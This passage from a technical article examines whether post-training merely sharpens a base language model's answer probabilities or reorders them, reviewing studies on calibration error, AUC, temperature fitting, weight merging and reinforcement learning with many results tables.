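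The base model's most likely number poorly predicted the post-trained model's. For $N = 30$, only 3 of the 15 pairs had the same most likely number before and after post-training. A pure rescaling of the answer distribution would have kept it the same in all 15. Post-training also did not raise the probability of any single number in every pair. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

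Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence for reordering. First, the base models saw two solved examples, while the post-trained models received a chat prompt and a reply that already began with "Answer:". Some of the change could come from this difference, particularly for base models such as OLMo's, where the top answer was barely ahead, so a slightly different prompt might have changed it. Second, token-by-token temperature scaling can itself reorder numbers written with more than one token.

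Cases in which the base model already had a clear favorite are more convincing. The Qwen3-1.7B base model gave 17 a probability of 17.8%, more than five times what a uniform distribution would give it. The post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and 17 only 0.04%.

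## Calibration before and after post-training

In most matched comparisons on questions with a right answer, post-training raises a model's confidence in its leading answer much more than its accuracy, so calibration gets worse. Most of these studies report ECE without AUC, which makes it harder to tell whether post-training also changed how the answers rank by confidence.

### GPT-4

The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI described the base model as highly calibrated and wrote that post-training significantly hurt its calibration.

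GPT-4's plots cover all four options on each question, so options given a 2% probability count as well calibrated if about 2% of them are right. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) distinguishes ECE for the leading answer from class-wise ECE, which checks the probability of every option. A model can score differently on the two, so the plots aren't directly comparable with ECE figures for leading answers.

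The plots also can't show whether the order of the options changed. In the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the company wrote that RLHF doesn't improve exam performance and even lowers it unless developers take care. This fits a rescaling, which would leave accuracy on multiple-choice questions exactly where it was. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4 improved a great deal after RLHF, and changing the temperature can't make a different option lead. (OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.)

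### ECE in an overconfident model

If a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, we can drop the absolute values from the ECE formula, and the weighted sum reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE depends only on its average confidence and average accuracy. ECE then rises if the model becomes more confident or the questions get harder. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from medical licensing exams. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5, which had less medical knowledge, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

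*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The last column of the table is the sum of the instruction-tuned model's accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's mean confidence if it was overconfident in every bin.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Implied confidence after tuning |
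|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 | 88% |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, while ECE grew at least fivefold. Hu and colleagues also measured confidence directly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Rescaling would produce results like these, but so would post-training that corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others.

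### How many answers changed

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, studied three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy (grade-school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). In this table, answer entropy is shown as a fraction of its maximum, and ECE is calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, base → tuned | Entropy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
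|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 0.24 → 0.13 | 0.069 → 0.113 |
| | MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.43 → 0.13 | 0.044 → 0.213 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.084 → 0.102 |
| | MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 0.012 → 0.223 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 0.74 → 0.27 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
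| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.080 → 0.085 |
| | MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.005 → 0.059 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 0.36 → 0.22 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

After post-training, entropy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all nine comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. Llama's calibration on ARC-Easy hardly changed, while Mistral's ECE on CommonsenseQA tripled even as its accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

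Proskurina and colleagues also compared the rationales that both versions of a model wrote when they chose the same answer to a CommonsenseQA question, after trimming the rationales to equal length. The five rationales for each question resembled one another more after instruction tuning in all three families. Within the rationales, the share of distinct word pairs barely changed for Qwen and rose for the other two. The comparison covers only wording, and Proskurina and colleagues didn't report confidence or ECE for these questions.

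The number of questions that qualified limits how many answers can have changed. Of the 1,200 questions, 1,104 qualified for Qwen, 904 for Mistral and 1,065 for Llama. Some of the others may have been excluded only because their rationales couldn't be matched, so instruction tuning changed at most 8% of Qwen's answers, 25% of Mistral's and 11% of Llama's. The differences in accuracy imply that it changed at least about 3%, 12% and 5%. Most answers stayed the same, but a pure rescaling would have changed none of them. Some of the changes could come from a different bias toward certain answer letters.

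Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly and that RLHF afterward did little further harm. In the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, SFT preserved calibration better than DPO, which damaged it. The difference may arise because the instruction-tuned model that Zhu and colleagues used for RLHF had gone through its SFT data three times, and log loss protects calibration only until a model begins to overfit.

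### Why high entropy looks calibrated near chance

A model that guesses at random among four options and assigns each a 25% probability is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence equals its chance of being right. When accuracy is close to chance, a low expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) had seven models classify sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct causal relationship, a conditional one, a correlation or none of these. With four categories, the maximum entropy is 1.39 nats. Two of the models, called Dolly, are instruction-tuned versions of Pythia base models, so each Dolly model shares its pretrained weights with its base model.

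| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-7b (base) | 25.1% | 1.32 | 0.13 |
| Dolly-v2-7b (tuned) | 24.0% | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-12b (base) | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| Dolly-v2-12b (tuned) | 21.2% | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Suppose a model is right 25% of the time regardless of its confidence. Its ECE is then its mean confidence minus 0.25, so raising mean confidence from 38% to 61% would increase ECE from 0.13 to 0.36, about the same change as between Pythia-7b and Dolly-v2-7b. Instruction tuning made the model more confident in answers that were no better than guesses, and the base model's lower ECE doesn't mean it understood the sentences any better.

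These pairs can't show whether instruction tuning reordered the answers or damaged a representation, since the base models' rankings contained little correct information. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues blame the failures on a lack of structured causal representation, but acknowledge that the models may have learned the causal patterns and failed to apply them. The models may also not have attempted the task at all. In the original set of sentences, always answering "no relationship" would have been right about 42% of the time, well above the 32.8% accuracy of the best model tested.

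### When ECE worsens but ranking doesn't

ECE and AUC, the measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, can change independently. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and has one level of confidence for 50 of them and a lower level for the rest:

| Hypothetical model | Higher-confidence half | Lower-confidence half | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% confident, 35 right | 50% confident, 25 right | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
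| Post-trained, same ranking | 99% confident, 35 right | 90% confident, 25 right | 60% | 0.345 | 0.60 |
| Post-trained, better ranking | 99% confident, 40 right | 90% confident, 20 right | 60% | 0.345 | 0.71 |

Both post-trained models are badly overconfident. But the first model's confidence is still as useful as the base model's for deciding which answers to double-check, and the second model's is more useful. ECE doesn't show this difference between the two post-trained models.

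*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 for its answer on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Within those groups, the reported probabilities can't distinguish answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely, even if the logits could.

### GRPO with and without a KL penalty

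Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 base models on math problems, with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They sampled ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. They calculated ECE on TruthfulQA, which is far from the training data.

| Base model | Training | MATH (four attempts) | TruthfulQA | ECE |
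|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| | GRPO, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| | GRPO, KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| | GRPO, capped penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| | GRPO, no penalty | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| | GRPO, KL penalty | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
| | GRPO, capped penalty | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

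The KL penalty preserved most of the base models' calibration but gave up about half of the gain in mathematics. The capped version, which Li, Cao and colleagues propose, kept most of both. It compares the trained model $\pi$ with a mixture of itself and the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\alpha\,\pi(o) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

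The denominator is always at least $\alpha\,\pi(o)$, so the logarithm can't exceed $\log(1/\alpha) \approx 0.22$. With an ordinary KL penalty, the logarithm grows without limit as the base model's probability for a token approaches zero. The cap reduces the penalty for learning solutions to which the base model assigned very low probability.

Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the higher ECE without a penalty partly to overconfidence, but it may owe more to wrong answers. The 3B model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 14 points, which could have raised ECE by as much as 0.14 even if the model's confidence on each question had stayed the same. The actual increase was 0.11. In the 7B model, accuracy fell by 15 points and ECE rose by 0.06. (The comparison is approximate, because the accuracy figures come from single attempts and ECE from majority answers.)

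The loss of accuracy also does not prove that GRPO reordered the answers. If a base model assigns a probability of 60% to a common misconception and 40% to the correct answer, a single sample is correct 40% of the time. Sharpening the distribution lowers that rate, even though the misconception was already the most likely answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the 3B model only on its successful attempts or only on its failed ones. Without a KL penalty, ECE rose in both cases, but confidence changed in opposite directions. Training on successes raised ECE to 0.190 and made the model overconfident, while training on failures raised it to 0.242 and made the model less confident even when it was right.

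Their experiments didn't measure whether models were still more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, which compares the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities. Afterward, it gave both groups higher probabilities, and the gap between them was narrower. Rewarding entropy during training reduced both effects, and penalizing it increased them.

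Jin and colleagues take the narrower gap as a sign that the model had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That may be true, but dividing every log-probability by three would also raise the values in both groups and shrink the gap to a third, without changing AUC.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can measure its confidence at several points. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and trained it further on math problems in three ways. The methods were SFT on correct solutions from a stronger teacher model, RLVR, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

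Their confidence score for a position in the text uses the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log p(v).$$

More peaked distributions get higher scores. With $k = 2$, a 50–50 split scores 0.69 and a 99–1 split scores 2.31. The score isn't a probability, so ECE doesn't apply, and the study measures how well the score ranks problems and solutions.

The table gives averages over four math benchmarks. The AUC measures how well the model's confidence before it starts reasoning predicts whether a majority vote over its solutions will be right. In the last column, the vote includes only the 10% of solutions with the highest average confidence.

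| Model | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy, all vote | Accuracy, top 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence became the best guide to which finished solutions were right. Before reasoning, however, its confidence was higher on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. The AUC was below 0.5 on every benchmark, ranging from 0.18 to 0.46. This early score is based on the first token of the solution, which is rarely part of the answer, so it may mostly measure how strongly the model favors a particular opening phrase rather than a reversed sense of difficulty.

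Li, Du and colleagues stopped solutions partway through when confidence fell below a threshold. This helped the SFT model most clearly. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9% while it used only 30% of its usual tokens. After on-policy distillation, confidence was informative early in a solution, but toward the end wrong solutions had higher confidence than right ones.

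A single calibration score would be a misleading summary of any of these models. But the study can't show whether their representations changed, because each model's scores come from its own text.

### Verbalized confidence

Models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested assistants trained with human feedback. They found that ChatGPT's and GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

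Later results are less favorable. Proskurina and colleagues showed each model the answer it had chosen and asked for the probability that it was correct. Across six models and three benchmarks, token probabilities had a lower ECE than these stated probabilities in 17 of 18 cases and tied in the other. The models were much smaller than GPT-4 and were tested only on multiple-choice questions, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

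Instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence in six of the nine comparisons but worsened the calibration of token probabilities in all nine. On ARC-Easy, the Llama base model was very underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 49% and an accuracy of 82%. Tuning raised its average confidence to 90% without changing its accuracy, which reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.330 to 0.085. The base model had probably not learned how to respond to a request for a probability.

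After post-training, a model's confidence also depends on the format of the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. Since the answer is identical, this difference can't come from what the model knows about the question.

Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily teach it to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a form of SFT designed to improve calibration did so, but AUC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, fell from 0.657 to 0.612 on questions unlike the training data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and accurate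 confidence worked best when it followed this SFT.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a failed attempt to get calibration from reinforcement learning alone. The reward combined correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. The Brier score is a proper score, so in theory it favors honest probabilities. But in the longest run (437 steps), Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

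| Steps | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–42 | 72.3% | 0.917 | 0.194 | 0.687 |
| 215–257 | 80.9% | 0.930 | 0.121 | 0.704 |
| 344–386 | 68.8% | 0.910 | 0.222 | 0.689 |

In each row, expected calibration error (ECE) equals confidence minus accuracy. ECE fell by more than a third and then nearly doubled, almost entirely because accuracy rose and then fell. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so a better setup might work. Supervised fine-tuning from the same checkpoint reduced ECE to 0.031.

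### Averaging the weights of base and post-trained models

Hu and colleagues restored some of the lost calibration by combining the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In the simplest form, a coefficient $\lambda$ sets the mixture:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Their main experiments used a spherical version of this formula, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight-line averaging gave similar results. Neither needs any further training. These are the figures for Gemma 3 12B, with accuracy and ECE measured on MMLU-Pro:

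| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | ECE | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% |

At $\lambda = 0.4$, the merged model was more accurate than either parent, and its ECE was less than half that of the tuned model. But it was still far less well calibrated than the base model and had lost much of its ability to follow instructions. The trade-off was better for Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. At $\lambda = 0.9$, its accuracy was slightly above the tuned model's, and its ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074.

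Averaging could restore calibration even if post-training had left the model's representations untouched. Suppose post-training had only multiplied the output layer's weights by 4, which is the same as dividing the temperature by 4. Straight-line averaging with $\lambda = 0.4$ would reduce that factor from 4 to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2$. This would flatten the distribution and lower confidence without changing any activation before the output layer.

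In that case, accuracy would be the same for every $\lambda$, but Gemma's rose and then fell, so post-training must have changed some of the leading answers as well as their probabilities. Merging alters all the layers at once, so it can't show whether those changes came from different representations or a different readout.

The merged models work, which suggests that post-training left the two networks broadly compatible, since averaging two independently trained networks usually produces a poor one. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute their results to the tendency of fine-tuned models to stay connected to their starting point by a path of intermediate models that also perform well. But networks can be compatible in this sense and still represent a question differently.

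## Testing whether post-trained answers are rescaled base-model answers

Calibration scores compare a model's answers with the correct ones, so testing whether post-training only sharpened the answer distribution requires comparing the assistant with its base model. If post-training only sharpened the distribution, applying the same temperature to the assistant's answers on every question should recover the base model's distribution.

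### Fitting a temperature and an affine map

For the rivers, dividing the assistant's logits by 4 turns 93.3, 5.8, 0.8 and 0.1% back into 50, 25, 15 and 10%. A proper test needs many questions and a single temperature for all of them:

1. Give both models the same questions, in formats they follow, and average out the effect of option order.
2. On some of the questions, fit the temperature that brings the assistant's distribution closest to the base model's.
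3. On the remaining questions, measure how much divergence is left.
4. Fit a more flexible affine map on the first group, and check whether it leaves less divergence on the second.
5. Compare how the two models rank the options, starting with the top answer.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, carry out the second step with the KL divergence. If $p(x)$ is the base model's distribution on question $x$ and $g(x)$ is the assistant's logits, the fitted temperature is

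$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau>0}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(g(x)/\tau)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

They wanted to repair calibration without an answer key, but the same fit can test for rescaling.

The remaining divergence is hard to interpret on its own. A very high temperature makes the assistant's distribution uniform, which nearly matches the base model's distribution if that was almost uniform too. For base probabilities of 26, 25, 25 and 24%, a uniform distribution leaves a divergence of only 0.0004 nats. A fitted temperature should therefore count as a success only if it does clearly better than a uniform distribution.

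Raising the temperature of both models also hides differences between them. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) proves that when a base model and its post-trained version both run at temperature $T$, their divergence is at most $\Delta^2/(8T^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the range of the differences between their logits. Raising $T$ from 1 to 4 lowers this bound by a factor of 16, even if the two models rank the options in opposite orders.

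The affine map in step 4 replaces each logit $z_i$ with $w_i z_i + b_i$, so every answer letter has its own scale and shift. *probly* (2026) calls this vector scaling and notes that it can correct errors specific to one class, which a single temperature can't. The shifts can account for a changed preference for the letter A. If they remove most of the remaining divergence, post-training probably changed the model's letter bias more than how it evaluates the content of the answers.

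If a lot of divergence remains, post-training may have sharpened some questions more than others. The KL-regularized optimum for a correctness reward can have this effect, keeping the options in order although no single temperature fits. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) compared one temperature with a separate temperature for each question, using a Llama model and a set of target answer distributions:

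| Method | Average distance from the targets |
|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.22 |
| One temperature | 0.17 |
| One temperature per question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.12 (training questions), 0.13 (test questions) |

Rescaling the base model's answers separately for each question brought them as close to the targets as fine-tuning did, but it required knowing the targets in advance. The fine-tuned model came nearly as close on questions it wasn't trained on. Two distributions can be similarly far from the targets but differ from each other, so we still need to compare their rankings.

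### Changed top answers

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a base model and its post-trained version had different top answers. Pure rescaling would never change the top answer. Across model pairs, the median rate of disagreement was 28.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems.

A single temperature can't fully explain these figures, but they probably overstate how often post-training reversed a clear preference. A small change in letter bias can switch the top answer when two options are nearly tied. Near-ties are probably common when a model has to choose an answer to a math problem without working it out first.

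Luo, Lin and colleagues' measure of relative support helps identify the near-ties. It divides the probability the base model gives the assistant's answer by the probability the base model gives its own top answer. If the assistant switches from the Volga to the Danube, relative support is 25/50, or 0.5. A switch to the Elbe is a much sharper reversal, with relative support of 0.2.

Disagreements also distort the fitted temperature. If the assistant is confident in an option that the base model considers unlikely, the best match on that question may be for the assistant to have no preference at all, which requires an infinite temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues state that this happens whenever the base model gives the assistant's answer a probability below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. With two options they are right, but with more there are exceptions. Luo, Lin and colleagues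 derive the exact condition. For a single question, the best temperature is finite if and only if

$$\sum_i p_i z_i > \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i,$$

where $p_i$ are the base model's probabilities and $z_i$ the assistant's logits. Suppose the assistant's logits are 5 for the Elbe, 4.9 for the Volga and 0 for the other two rivers. The base model gives the Elbe only 10%, but it gives the Volga 50%. The left side is 2.95 and the right side 2.475, so the best temperature is finite, at about 13.

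When researchers fit one temperature to all the questions, those on which the base and post-trained models disagree tend to push it too high, which makes the post-trained model underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. This is sensible for repairing calibration, but it would be circular as a test of rescaling because it leaves out every question that could refute the hypothesis.

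### Repairing calibration with one temperature

The classic evidence for the sharpening view comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022). They found that an assistant trained with RLHF from one of their base models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. If RLHF had only sharpened the base model's probabilities by this factor, it would have turned 2:1 odds between two answers into about 5.7:1. Kadavath and colleagues also mention earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

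Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix. But the method still works well on newer models. Luo, Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each subject in MMLU and cut the average ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. On MedMCQA, Luo, Lin and colleagues used the same method to cut the 4B version's ECE from 50.4% to 9.2%, and to 2.9% when they gave the disagreements partial weight.

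Correcting a post-trained model's calibration with a single temperature is only weak evidence that its answers are rescaled base-model answers. A single temperature can lower a model's average confidence, and excess confidence accounts for most of the ECE of a very overconfident model. Luo, Wang and colleagues also reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0% by fitting its temperature to the Gemma 3 12B base model, even though Gemma comes from a different company and GPT-4o's answers are not rescaled Gemma answers.

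### Base and RLVR models over many attempts

When models write out their reasoning, we can't list every possible solution with its probability. Researchers instead compare which problems each model can solve. They use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on math, code and visual reasoning. For code, the starting models had already been post-trained. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems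 it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues also computed the probability that the base model assigned to the RLVR model's solutions to two competition problems. These solutions were about as probable as the more likely of the base model's own solutions. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at reaching solutions it could already produce and doesn't give it new ones.

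Their conclusion is compatible with a large change in how answers rank. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer in 40% of its attempts and the right one in 10%, and RLVR swaps these rates. The base model could already produce the right answer, but lowering the temperature of its answer distribution would have made that answer rarer.

Yue and colleagues tested temperature more directly by raising the RLVR model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. If RLVR had only multiplied every token's logits by a constant, this should have restored the base model's performance. The higher temperature improved pass@k slightly, but the RLVR model still performed worse than the base model. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found a similar limit on tasks that involve tools and websites. Higher temperatures usually recovered some of the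 problems that post-trained models had lost at large $k$, but no single temperature improved both coverage at large $k$ and single-attempt accuracy.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, varied the starting model's temperature instead. They compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 math competition. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B did not match Polaris within 128 attempts per problem. When they pooled its attempts at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it solved 27 problems, as many as Polaris.

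The improvement doesn't seem to come only from extra attempts. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of attempts at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no additional problems, while spreading a similar number over different temperatures solved two more.

This is good evidence that the starting model could already solve most of the problems that reinforcement learning made easier, but not that the RL model is a rescaled version of it. Rescaling would use a single temperature, whereas the experiment pooled attempts from many, and the two models failed on different problems. Qwen3-4B had also already been post-trained, so the experiment tests an additional round of reinforcement learning rather than all of post-training.

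### Replacing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which of an RL model's token choices account for its better performance. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and gave both models 120 AIME problems. In their main experiment, they sampled each token of a solution from the base model unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case they used the RL model's most likely token. The models' most likely tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

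| How the solution was written | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| RL model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The replacements recovered about 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The two middle rows help separate sharpening from reordering. Starting the base model's response with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, produced about a third of the improvement. Making the base model use its own most likely tokens where the two models disagreed, a local form of sharpening, added only 1.5 points of accuracy. Using the RL model's most likely tokens there instead raised accuracy by another 3.7 points.

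A global temperature applied to each token would change how concentrated the probabilities are at every position, but not which token is most probable. If reinforcement learning had done only that, the models would always have had the same most probable token, and the program would have sampled only from the base model.

Sharpening whole solutions, by raising the probability of each complete solution to a power and normalizing, can change which token is most probable. It can also change which answer is most probable when one answer has several wordings.

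Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility with power sampling, a method meant to draw from this kind of sharpened distribution. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, it recovered 18% to 27% of the improvement in three model pairs. On AIME it gave no consistent benefit. However, the sampler handled long solutions poorly, leaving 22% of AIME responses without a final answer, compared with 12% under ordinary sampling. A better sampler might recover more, so whole-solution sharpening looks insufficient to explain the improvement but isn't ruled out.

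With many attempts, the combined program solved more problems than the RL model:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with RL replacements | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the RL model at 256 attempts is 0.8 to 11.0 points, while the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each complete solution, in proportions that gave the same single-attempt accuracy, reached only 61.45%. Setting the RL model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 didn't close the gap either.

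So a model can keep most of the accuracy it gains from reinforcement learning while avoiding most of the loss of variety that comes with it. But this result covers only small models and one type of task, and we don't know which replacements matter. In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

### Training a model to match a stated distribution

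Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less concentrated. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from named distributions, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. They trained one version on the exact target probabilities and the other on samples. They then tested the models on types of distribution that weren't in the training data.

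For comparison, they ran the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. No temperature matched fine-tuning in both the share of valid answers and the fit to the target. Raising the temperature of Qwen3-14B from 1 to 3 reduced its distance from the targets from 0.246 to 0.209, whereas the fine-tuned versions reached 0.097 and 0.116. At a temperature of 3, none of the models gave a valid number more than 30% of the time, because a higher temperature also makes tokens that aren't numbers more likely.

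Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, both fine-tuned versions did better than temperature adjustment on 10 of the 12 models. Changing the temperature can't make a number more likely than those the model ranks above it, which is also why temperature couldn't explain the new favorites in Ansari's number-choice study.

This experiment shows that fine-tuning can reorder a model's outputs in ways that changing the temperature can't. It leaves open whether ordinary post-training does so, because most of the original models were already assistants and the training had an unusual goal.

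### The direction of probability estimates

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a change in direction. They asked models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two answers in percent, the skew is

$$\text{skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-).$$

A model that assigns a 70% chance to success and 45% to failure has a skew of +15, which they interpret as optimism. The table shows the average skew over 60 scenarios for ten base models and their post-trained versions.

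| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |

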